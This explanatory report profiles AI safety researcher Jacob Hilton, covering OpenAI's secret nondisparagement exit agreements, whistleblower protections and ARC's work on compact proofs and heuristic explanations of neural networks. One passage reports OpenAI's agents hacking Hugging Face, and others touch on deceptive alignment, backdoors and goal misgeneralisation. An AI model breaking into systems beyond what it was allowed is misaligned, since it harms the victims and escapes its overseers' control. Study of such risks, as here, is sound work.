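# Jacob Hilton's X account: OpenAI's exit agreements and the Alignment Research Center's theory of heuristic explanations

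## Who Jacob Hilton is and what the account covers

Jacob Hilton is an AI safety researcher who trained as a mathematician. He worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and moved in 2023 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His account on X (formerly Twitter), @JacobHHilton, is known for two subjects. The first is OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Hilton disclosed on X that he had signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI, or to reveal the promise itself, to keep equity he had already earned. The second is ARC's research. ARC is trying to understand neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, using a kind of reasoning looser than mathematical proof.

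### Career

Hilton holds a doctorate from the University of Leeds in set theory, the study of infinite collections and the axioms underlying the rest of mathematics. Hilton's work at OpenAI was more applied. *Jacob Hilton*, a short profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists the topics of that work as reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Scaling laws are regularities in how performance improves with more data, parameters or computing power. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

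*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Hilton released in October 2022, combines two of those interests. The model that predicts people's preferences only approximates human judgement, so if training optimizes too heavily for its score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The paper measured how this gap between score and quality grows. Hilton also worked on WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web before answering a question.

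Hilton left OpenAI in spring 2023. In an X thread on 24 May 2024, Hilton dated the departure to "a little over a year ago". By 12 June 2023, Hilton had signed a recruitment notice for ARC with its founder, Paul Christiano, and the researcher Mark Xu. The notice appears in Hilton's dated list of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety community debates.

### The 2022 defence of OpenAI

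The same list contains "Common misconceptions about OpenAI", a post from 25 August 2022 that Hilton wrote while still an employee and that drew 154 comments. He sorted impressions of the company that he often encountered into correct and incorrect, and added some opinions at the end. He disclosed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, and wrote that the views were his own.

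In the post, Hilton conceded that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful). He counted roughly 100 of them, compared with 30 on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and 15 on policy. He also conceded that most employees had not joined chiefly to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI might cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that most interpretability research had stopped after a group of staff left around the end of 2020 and founded a rival company, Anthropic.

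Hilton then rejected five other impressions of OpenAI. He wrote that it did work on alignment methods for systems too capable for humans to supervise. Most of the people who had worked on alignment there had not gone to Anthropic. Of the seven members of the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. The company was not purely for-profit, since a nonprofit board oversaw it. Its leaders knew about the danger of a race between developers, and they did not dismiss existential risk. In his opinion, the leadership cared about reducing that risk, and OpenAI was a great place to work for anyone who wanted to do the same. He also thought the company should put more of its effort into alignment. He guessed, with much uncertainty, that he would slow down its capabilities work if forced to choose between that and speeding it up.

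Many readers disliked the post. In the top comment, with around 185 points, a reader argued that almost nobody held three of the five "misconceptions". The commenter accepted that Hilton's figure on the Anthropic split was literally true but called it misleading, because it played down how many safety-minded people had left over what they saw as recklessness. The commenter thought only the last of the five, about leaders who dismiss the risk, fairly answered something critics really said, and that the post as a whole was much like "safetywashing", the use of safety work to make a company look more careful than it is. Another reader made the point by satirically rewriting the post as a friendly clarification of common misconceptions about the tobacco company Philip Morris.

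Others disputed the numbers. One put the count of full-time safety researchers at about ten, arguing that projects such as WebGPT and InstructGPT (a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions) were really capabilities work. Another critic doubted that anyone on such projects had seriously considered whether they might do harm. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, replied that he had discussed this with the WebGPT team early on and had told them the case for serious risk was very weak. The critic withdrew the claim but still had a low opinion of the research.

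Hilton's replies were short and mostly conciliatory. He warned that rhetoric like the Philip Morris comparison would discourage OpenAI employees from engaging with the alignment community. When a reader objected that this sounded wrong coming from an OpenAI employee, he apologised in case it had read as a threat and said he did not intend to withdraw. He added a note to the post saying that the figure about the seven team members did not give a complete picture of the split. He also explained that he had called the disagreements over OpenAI's strategy "empirical" because he thought they came more from different predictions than from different values.

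The critics were right about the Anthropic figure. It is accurate for one team, but the people who left had worked in many parts of the company, some of them in engineering jobs that no list of alignment staff would include. Hilton later reviewed the post, probably around the end of 2023, when the site was looking back at writing from 2022. He said that his main regret was mentioning Anthropic and that readers had found the post more defensive than he intended. If that date is right, he was then under a contract that forbade him to criticise OpenAI or to mention the contract itself. Nothing indicates that he would have written the review differently without the contract, but readers at the time could not have known to ask whether it had influenced him.

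In May 2024, with the contracts now public, another user asked how the post looked in hindsight. Hilton answered that, as far as he knew, the individual points still held up, except for the opinions that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk and that the quarrels over strategy were largely empirical. He was now less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about. He also thought the post had perhaps overstated how great a place the company was to work on the problem, so its general thrust seemed off. At least one commenter thought this answer was too easy on him, and said he deserved some sympathy for having been naive but also a good part of the blame for defending the company. The episode is relevant to the 2024 thread because it shows that Hilton had no history of hostility to OpenAI and had lost some of his standing among safety researchers by defending it.

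### Views on AI risk

Hilton's estimate of the danger from AI is moderate by the standards of the field. He put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1–10% in *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, last edited on 12 October 2023. AI Impacts introduced him as a member of ARC's theory team, so he gave the estimate in his first months after leaving OpenAI.

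The estimate rests on two judgements. Hilton thought there was a strong case that AI systems will become very powerful, citing the analogy with the human brain, theoretical reasons to expect neural networks to be able to learn, and the observed gains from adding computing power. He thought the evidence that such systems will be misaligned was much less certain. He found the general argument from powerful systems more persuasive than any particular story of how things go wrong.

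Most of the detail concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one perfectly in training but differs from it in situations that training did not cover. Hilton thought this was already very common and was appearing at increasingly high levels of abstraction. No model had yet done anything like seizing power to make a cup of coffee, but this did not reassure him, because the systems of 2023 could not reason at that level. However, the failures people had seen were easy to explain, and it was easy to imagine fixing them with more training data. He expected that to keep working to some extent, but saw reasons to fear it might not be enough for later models. He knew of no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time. He attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment, with deliberate misuse among the other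 causes.

One interview cannot establish much about AI risk itself. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the introduction to the series, acknowledges that everyone interviewed was already concerned about AI risk and spent work time reducing it, which gave them expertise but also an incentive to see the evidence as strong. The interview is more useful for understanding Hilton. Someone who believes that powerful systems are coming, and is unsure whether they will generalise safely, has good reason to want a way to predict how a network will behave in new situations.

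### The Alignment Research Center

That is roughly what ARC is trying to provide. Christiano founded it in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (December 2025), an account of a two-week visit. Its former branch for evaluating AI models, ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation called METR.

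The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its present research as a search for "formal mechanistic explanations" of what neural networks do, and its immediate task as "outperforming random sampling". Sampling, the usual way to learn how a network behaves, means running it on many random inputs and counting the results. It is dependable but slow. Halving the error in an estimated frequency takes four times as many runs, and a thousand runs have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. ARC wants to estimate how a network will tend to behave from the numbers inside it, more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing.

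ARC's researchers also work in an unusual way. They abandon an algorithm as soon as they see a plausible way it could eventually fail, which lets them reject most ideas without building anything. They accept that they may overlook a method that would have worked because real networks have helpful structure that the worst case lacks.

Hilton was executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a time, and profiles such as the one from MATS still give him that title. In 2026 Christiano, who had been working on AI safety for the US government, returned to take the post, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. Hilton is neither a board member nor an officer. Christiano describes ARC's business as "white-box analysis of neural networks", where "white-box" means that the analyst may look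 inside the system instead of only watching its outputs.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has also named Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He will recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his remaining government role. Hilton, who publicly objected in 2024 to how OpenAI treated its former staff, now works under someone who helps govern the company. This doesn't affect what Hilton wrote in 2024, but it is relevant to Hilton's future posts about OpenAI.

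### The posts

Hilton's research posts accompany a series of articles that he wrote, one of them with Xu, and published on both ARC's site and LessWrong. "Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting" came out on 25 June 2024, "Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment" on 6 September and "A bird's eye view of ARC's research" on 23 October. News outlets embedded his posts about OpenAI but had no reason to embed his research threads, so this report has to rely on the articles instead.

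A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its settings, often billions of numbers, come from a training process rather than a programmer's choices, so nobody can tell from reading them why the network gives the answers it does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network's behaviour in terms of what its internal parts compute. Formal verification, an older and stricter discipline, means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for example that no input within a given range can produce a forbidden output. The June article is about what could replace such proofs when networks grow too large for them.

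The posts about OpenAI are better preserved. Hetzner's (2024) *Fortune* article, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, embedded the first post of the 24 May 2024 thread, with its date and Hilton's handle. In that post, Hilton wrote that he had signed his exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* quotes the same words and one later post, and paraphrases others.

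Vested equity is a stake in a company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed period, and normally expects to keep after leaving. At OpenAI it took the form of Profit Participation Units (PPUs), which for many employees were worth more than their salary. A nondisparagement clause forbids someone from criticising a company, even truthfully. OpenAI's came with a second clause that kept the agreement itself secret.

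OpenAI was a private company, so the holder of a PPU could not sell it on a stock exchange. Holders got their chance to sell in tender offers, sale rounds that OpenAI arranged from time to time. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the start of June 2024, points out that OpenAI could therefore put pressure on someone who would not sign either by threatening to take back their equity or by leaving them with no way to sell it.

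## How OpenAI's exit agreement worked and what Hilton said about it

### The documents

OpenAI had power over departing employees because of the terms of their equity grants. Employees held their units through Aestas Management Company, and their grant agreements let them keep vested units after leaving only if they signed a further document. OpenAI (2024) reminded resigning employees of this in its standard exit letter, which gave them 60 days to sign "a release of claims agreement" or lose the units.

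Departing employees commonly sign a release of claims, which gives up their right to sue, usually in exchange for a payment such as severance. Most of OpenAI's general release was a broad waiver of this kind, covering pay, discrimination and even whistleblowing claims. But signers also took on two obligations that had little to do with lawsuits.

The agreement required the signer to keep its terms confidential "now and forever". The signer could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and was liable if any of them talked. A nondisparagement clause also barred the signer from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it covered criticism of OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as of the company.

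Former employees who signed could not publish an essay critical of OpenAI, but they could still give information to government agencies. They also kept their rights under federal labour law, which protects workers who act together over their working conditions.

In return, OpenAI let the signer keep the vested units and gave nothing else. A signer who broke the agreement could owe OpenAI damages, its legal fees and the units. Private arbitrators in San Francisco would hear most disputes. The signer also had to declare that they were signing voluntarily and without duress.

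The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement on 17 May 2024, with help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI without signing. Piper wrote, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The secrecy clause covered only the agreement's terms, but this made little practical difference, since nobody who had signed could explain their silence without disclosing a term.

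Piper's second report for Vox, five days later, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the grant agreements allowed 60 days. OpenAI at first refused to give one departing employee more time to consult a lawyer, but it relented when people persisted. When departing employees disputed its right to cancel their equity, it warned instead that it might exclude them from future tender offers.

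The second threat, being left out of equity sales, was probably more serious. Cancelling vested equity would have been legally risky and very public. Leaving someone out of a sale required no action against them, and it could cost them nearly as much, since OpenAI was not publicly traded and had no takeover in prospect (CNBC, 2024). Holders could not easily give the equity away either. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a researcher at METR recalled that OpenAI had refused to let them donate their units or transfer them to another employee.

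### OpenAI's response

Sam Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He accepted that the exit papers should never have contained a provision for taking back equity, and said that he had not known about it but should have. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

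The leaked documents made this harder to believe. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Several passages in the papers, dated 10 April 2023, gave the company sweeping powers. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed such documents too. One was Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, whose signature appears on exit papers from as late as 29 April 2024. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February.

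Altman's signature rules out the idea that a lawyer put the power into the exit forms without anyone senior approving the papers behind it. It does not prove that he had read the relevant passages or knew how his staff were using them. His main defence, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, does not answer the complaint, because the company never has to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signs. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" to threaten vested equity.

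On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, confirming that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also announced that it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI apologised for not changing the language sooner.

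### Hilton's thread

Hilton posted his thread the next day. He said he had signed only to keep his equity. The Decoder reported that he also said he had left on good terms and had not intended to criticise OpenAI. He had publicly defended the company in 2022, which further suggests that OpenAI did not reserve the agreement for people it expected to cause trouble.

Hilton was still disappointed by the contract, which he thought did not fit a company that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By then, OpenAI had contacted him to release him from it. He gave the company the benefit of the doubt about its current intentions, but expected that former staff would still hesitate to speak. He wrote that because AI could transform so much, it was "imperative for major labs" to protect people "who wish to speak out in the public interest".

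The METR researcher, who had signed the agreement, wrote that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity or block its sale. The agreement affected them somewhat, mostly because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They had also assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Hilton's account matches the documents more closely, since the units were all that OpenAI offered. But the two accounts together suggest that the agreement could restrain even people who weren't worried about their equity.

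### Whether the releases were binding

The canaries post appeared about a week after the memo. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements, while only five had publicly reported a release. The secrecy clause made those numbers hard to interpret, because someone who was still bound could not say so. The post invited everyone who was free to announce it, because the more people did, the stronger the evidence would be that those who stayed silent were still bound.

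One worry was that the memo had no legal force. The general release could be amended only by "a writing signed by the Parties," and the former employees had not signed the emails OpenAI sent them. The METR researcher, whose email lifted the nondisparagement and non-solicitation provisions but not the rest of the agreement, raised this doubt. In some of the emails, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change.

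The wording of OpenAI's release partly answers this question. It requires signatures for amendments, but the next sentence does not require both signatures for waivers, in which one side gives up a right it holds. On that reading, OpenAI could use an email to give up its right to a former employee's silence. However, a waiver covers only the provision it names unless it expressly extends further, so other provisions could stay in force. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 got an email lifting the nondisparagement clause, then realised that they might still be unable to mention that the clause had existed. They asked the company's HR department for permission and kept quiet until they got it.

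The agreement was also arguably never enforceable, as the METR researcher's lawyers had advised. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI had offered only equity that the leaver had already earned. OpenAI could reply that the equity had depended on a release from the start, but the grant agreements called for a release of *claims*, and an employee who accepted that on joining had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. The argument seems strong to me against the ban, but weaker against the ordinary waiver of lawsuits. Even a good legal argument would not have helped a leaver who could not afford to lose the case.

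Piper, who joined the discussion, provided the best evidence on whether OpenAI had released most people. Before the memo, she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had since confirmed their release, and nobody had contacted her to say that they were still bound. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but could get a release by asking. The exceptions she knew of were mutual agreements, including the one with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably those with Anthropic's leaders.

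Piper's sample of half a dozen people was small, but it was better than the public announcements because she had found them before anyone knew who would be released. Hilton agreed with her. He wrote that OpenAI had sent him the same message and that he believed he was in the same category as most former employees. He thought few people had spoken up because most did not want to be associated with a controversy, or did not want to criticise OpenAI anyway.

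### How far the clauses reached

Hilton disagreed more sharply with the post's account of what the agreement had forbidden. Signers had promised "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with its employees, founders, suppliers, vendors or investors, among others. The post treated this as a ban on any action that might make the company less valuable. Under that reading, a former employee who later wrote AI regulations could break the contract by doing the job. Hilton argued that the provision was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post's author replied that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts or damages a business, but added a note acknowledging that Hilton might be right.

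He probably was, because the provision is about relationships with particular groups. A company's market value is not a relationship, and the listed groups do not include regulators or the general public. But the nondisparagement clause could still cover some of the same work. Another commenter gave the example of a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models did especially badly compared with its competitors'.

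The post had named several former OpenAI staff in influential safety and policy jobs, including Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute. Hilton doubted that such people had felt constrained in their official duties. He pointed out that people in neutral roles already have good reason not to disparage companies, and that several of the jobs required giving up any equity.

He then decided that this had come across too strongly and gave a more balanced view. He called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely, aggressively and secretively, given the technology it was building. He thought the harm was greater when the signer was prominent and credible, but still considered it a mistake to regard disparagement as part of these people's jobs. Suing anyone would have made OpenAI look extremely bad, he argued, so the contract's main effect depended on how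 constrained each person felt, and some might not have noticed the clause. He called most of the issue "moot" now that OpenAI had retracted the contract, but said the company might have other ways to retaliate. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

His critics replied that the issue was not moot, because people had already taken positions of public trust without revealing that they had promised not to criticise a company they might have to judge. One commenter defended the signatories by asking for evidence that the agreement had influenced a specific decision. Another answered that such evidence could hardly exist, since the contract's effect would be silence, which looks the same whatever its cause. I think the critics had the better argument. Hilton may well have been right about how his former colleagues behaved, but the secrecy clause prevented the public from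 checking.

### Access to share sales

The memo contained no promise about tender offers. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI planned to let holders sell some of their equity every year, but that current and former employees were increasingly worried about the company's power to decide who could take part. Former employees could reportedly sell up to $2 million in a round, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Later that month OpenAI reportedly gave both groups the same terms.

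Sales have continued since then. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, from June 2026, cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion over five years, in repeated sales open to current and former staff. In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm and replaced the units with ordinary stock. These sales suggest that people who left OpenAI could generally still sell. They are weaker evidence about critics, because excluding a few people would barely change a total this large.

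### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a rival AI developer, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Hilton signed it under his own name; six others stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for it by interfering with vested equity.
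- They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

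The first of these would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreement. The last was much more contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He thought it would let individual employees decide when to publish a laboratory's secrets, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also expected it to backfire on safety staff, because colleagues would stop including them in sensitive discussions.

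The signatories had tried to limit the principle by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. Until a company had set one up, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. Achiam's objection therefore applied most strongly at the time, when the process they were asking for did not yet exist.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage concerned Microsoft. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have given few details because they had little to reveal, or because they were still bound by confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI's releases had left in place. The METR researcher had already said that those agreements,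 along with companies' informal power over people's careers, were bigger obstacles to criticism than the nondisparagement clause.

Confidentiality can also give a company grounds to fire someone. OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. That June, thezvi argued in *OpenAI #8* that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext.

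### The 2025 court brief and later protections

In his next public action against OpenAI, in April 2025, Hilton and eleven other former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Fortune reported that the brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the motion for them. Less than two weeks later, Hilton also signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to free its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control. A year earlier, his exit agreement would have put him at risk for signing either document. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

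California has since made part of what Hilton asked for law. Under SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or punish them for doing so. The ban covers contracts as well as company policies. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

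The law protects less than the Right to Warn principles call for. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant responsibility inside the company. It does not protect someone who takes the same concern to a newspaper or posts it on X.

A dispute in October 2026 fell largely into that gap. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who said it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, into a hack of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because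 of how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied retaliating and said that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. The three made their case on X within days of losing their jobs. The old general release would have forbidden anyone who signed it from doing so.

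## From proofs about neural networks to heuristic explanations

Three weeks after the Right to Warn letter, Hilton published *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an ARC article about how anyone could be confident that a neural network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested. One approach is to prove it mathematically. Hilton argued that this will not work for large networks, and proposed replacing proofs with heuristic explanations, a looser kind of argument.

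He started from an experiment that ARC had funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a very small network is without checking every input.

### Proofs about a small network

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with only about 8,000 parameters. Its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

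The team first worked out how the networks found the largest number. Attention is the mechanism in a transformer that sets how much each input contributes to the output. In these networks, increasing a number by one multiplied its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually got most of the attention. The network then copied whichever number had the most.

Each proof combined a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculated a number from the network's parameters, and the argument showed that this number could not exceed the network's true accuracy for any parameters. The team measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program did.

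The longest proof used brute force, running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shortest was the trivial observation that the network is right at least 0% of the time. Between these extremes, the team wrote proofs that used what they had learned about the network.

The "cubic" proof checks only simple lists, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The team proved that if the network gets every simple list made from a given list's numbers right, it must get that list right too. The work therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, however long the list is. Because small numbers get little attention, the "sub-cubic" proofs reduce the work further by grouping together all the numbers far enough below the largest and assuming the most harmful one is present.

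The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the amount of arithmetic rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Trivial | none | 0% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly as proofs get shorter still. The less computationally intensive treatment of attention doesn't save much work in a network of this size, partly because the team found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying. It would have an advantage only in larger networks.

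Understanding the network helps much more when the lists are longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3. The cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy, in under two minutes.

The team also found that better explanations tended to give tighter guarantees. Some proofs replaced the network's attention calculation with a simplified version. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that the simplified version described more accurately. This suggested using proofs to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later recommended the method for explanations of any mechanism inside a network. Jason Gross, the lead author, told Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that the project had started as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring understanding because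 proofs were so hard to get.

### Why the guarantees weaken

Hilton mainly objects to proofs because they have to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. Each of these adds an error term, and the proof has to use its worst-case value.

In the networks the paper studies, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). One simple pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of the result. In the network the team studied most closely, this pattern had a strength of about 7,440, while the next strongest pattern had a strength of less than 15. After the team removed the main patterns, the remainder looked like random noise and changed the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85.

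The team could measure this error directly by multiplying the matrices. But they wanted a shorter proof, so they tried to bound it using only the size of the noise in each matrix. One standard measure of size gave a bound of 2,732, more than a thousand times the actual error, because the calculation has to allow for the noise in each matrix lining up with the noise in the next in the most damaging way. In the network itself, the noise mostly cancels out.

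A cleverer method reduced the limit to 5.67, but a faster version of it, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, gave a limit of 97. Using the faster version for attention cut the same network's guaranteed accuracy from about 64% to 29%.

Filan asked why they didn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this wouldn't take too much computation, even in a large network. But large networks also have non-linear steps between the multiplications, where the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs. A proof has to account for how all these steps might interact, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

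Hilton saw this as part of a wider difficulty in proving a lack of structure. To prove that the noise cancels out, someone has to show that no hidden pattern makes it add up. Similarly, mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, but they had no proof when he wrote. Hilton also gave the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data by a fixed rule. Its output looks random, but proving that it behaves that way can be infeasible.

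### Whether AI-written proofs change the argument

AI has become much better at writing proofs since Hilton wrote the article. In the summer of 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system, helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By March 2025 Gross thought, as he told Filan, that the best models could basically write the long, tedious proofs that software behaves as intended, at least with similar examples to follow. By 2026 AI was writing very long machine-checked proofs.

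Mathematicians can also sometimes prove a lack of structure. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, considers whether each whole number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. The answers look like coin flips, and mathematicians have proved that the two answers occur equally often in the long run. AI may well prove more results of this kind.

Proofs about networks have also been slow to write. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), compact proofs are hard to apply to larger models mainly because they are hard to write, and researchers had so far written them by hand. AI could plausibly remove that bottleneck.

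However, a proof that is easier to find may not give a better guarantee. Gross calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, regardless of how long it took to find. AI might discover cleverer arguments, like the one that reduced the error limit from 2,732 to 5.67. But it can't find a short proof where none exists, and Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. Also, a theorem about whole numbers needs proving only once, whereas the noise in a network depends on its parameters, so a proof about one network may not help with the next.

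Gross also told Filan that he didn't expect useful proofs about today's large models as companies deploy them. He saw more hope in high-stakes uses, where a developer might be willing to change a model to make proofs about it easier, for instance by training it to suppress the noise. He also thought it made more sense to prove things about the code an AI writes than about the AI itself. He had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, whereas Hilton called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". They seem to disagree mainly about whether developers could redesign their models to suit the proofs.

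### What a heuristic explanation is

Hilton proposes assuming, rather than trying to prove, that a system has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate based on that assumption. For example, no one knows of a pattern in the digits of π, so the best estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros.

Such an estimate would have to change if someone found a pattern that made zeros rarer, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later. Hilton hoped to make the conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, which is less demanding than allowing for every structure that might exist. ARC accepts that heuristic assumptions can fail, but argues that when one does, a better heuristic argument will explain why.

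Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already reason this way. Hilton's example is an image-recognition network in which one neuron responds to curves and passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron. Researchers conclude that the earlier neuron helps the later one detect curves. To prove this, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Instead, they assume that none does unless they find evidence otherwise.

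In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, tried the approach on the task of finding the largest number. The method roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms that the proof bounds. It tracks the range of values each quantity in the network might take, storing each range as ten representative values. Where it would be too difficult to work out how two quantities are related, it treats them as independent.

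The method estimated the accuracy of Wu's network, which handled lists of ten numbers, at 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. For lists of the same length, the cubic proof guaranteed only 91.4% on networks that were right 99.88% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu measured the average probability that the network assigned to the right answer and used only lists without repeated numbers. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

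A nearly perfect network is also an easy test, since a method biased towards high estimates would do well on it. Wu therefore added random noise to the network's parameters and tried the method on 100 of the resulting versions. The estimates followed the true accuracy but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. That error is small for a first attempt, but overestimating accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. The proofs could never overstate a network's accuracy, although they could badly understate it.

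### Surprise accounting

If explanations don't have to be proofs, researchers need another way to tell good ones from bad ones. Hilton proposed surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has explained it. An event with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit and ten heads in a row have ten.

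The total has two parts:

**Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation**

The surprise of the explanation counts the things that have to be true of the network for the explanation to fit, such as a particular component being one type rather than another. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks once those things are assumed. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added. A lower total means a better explanation.

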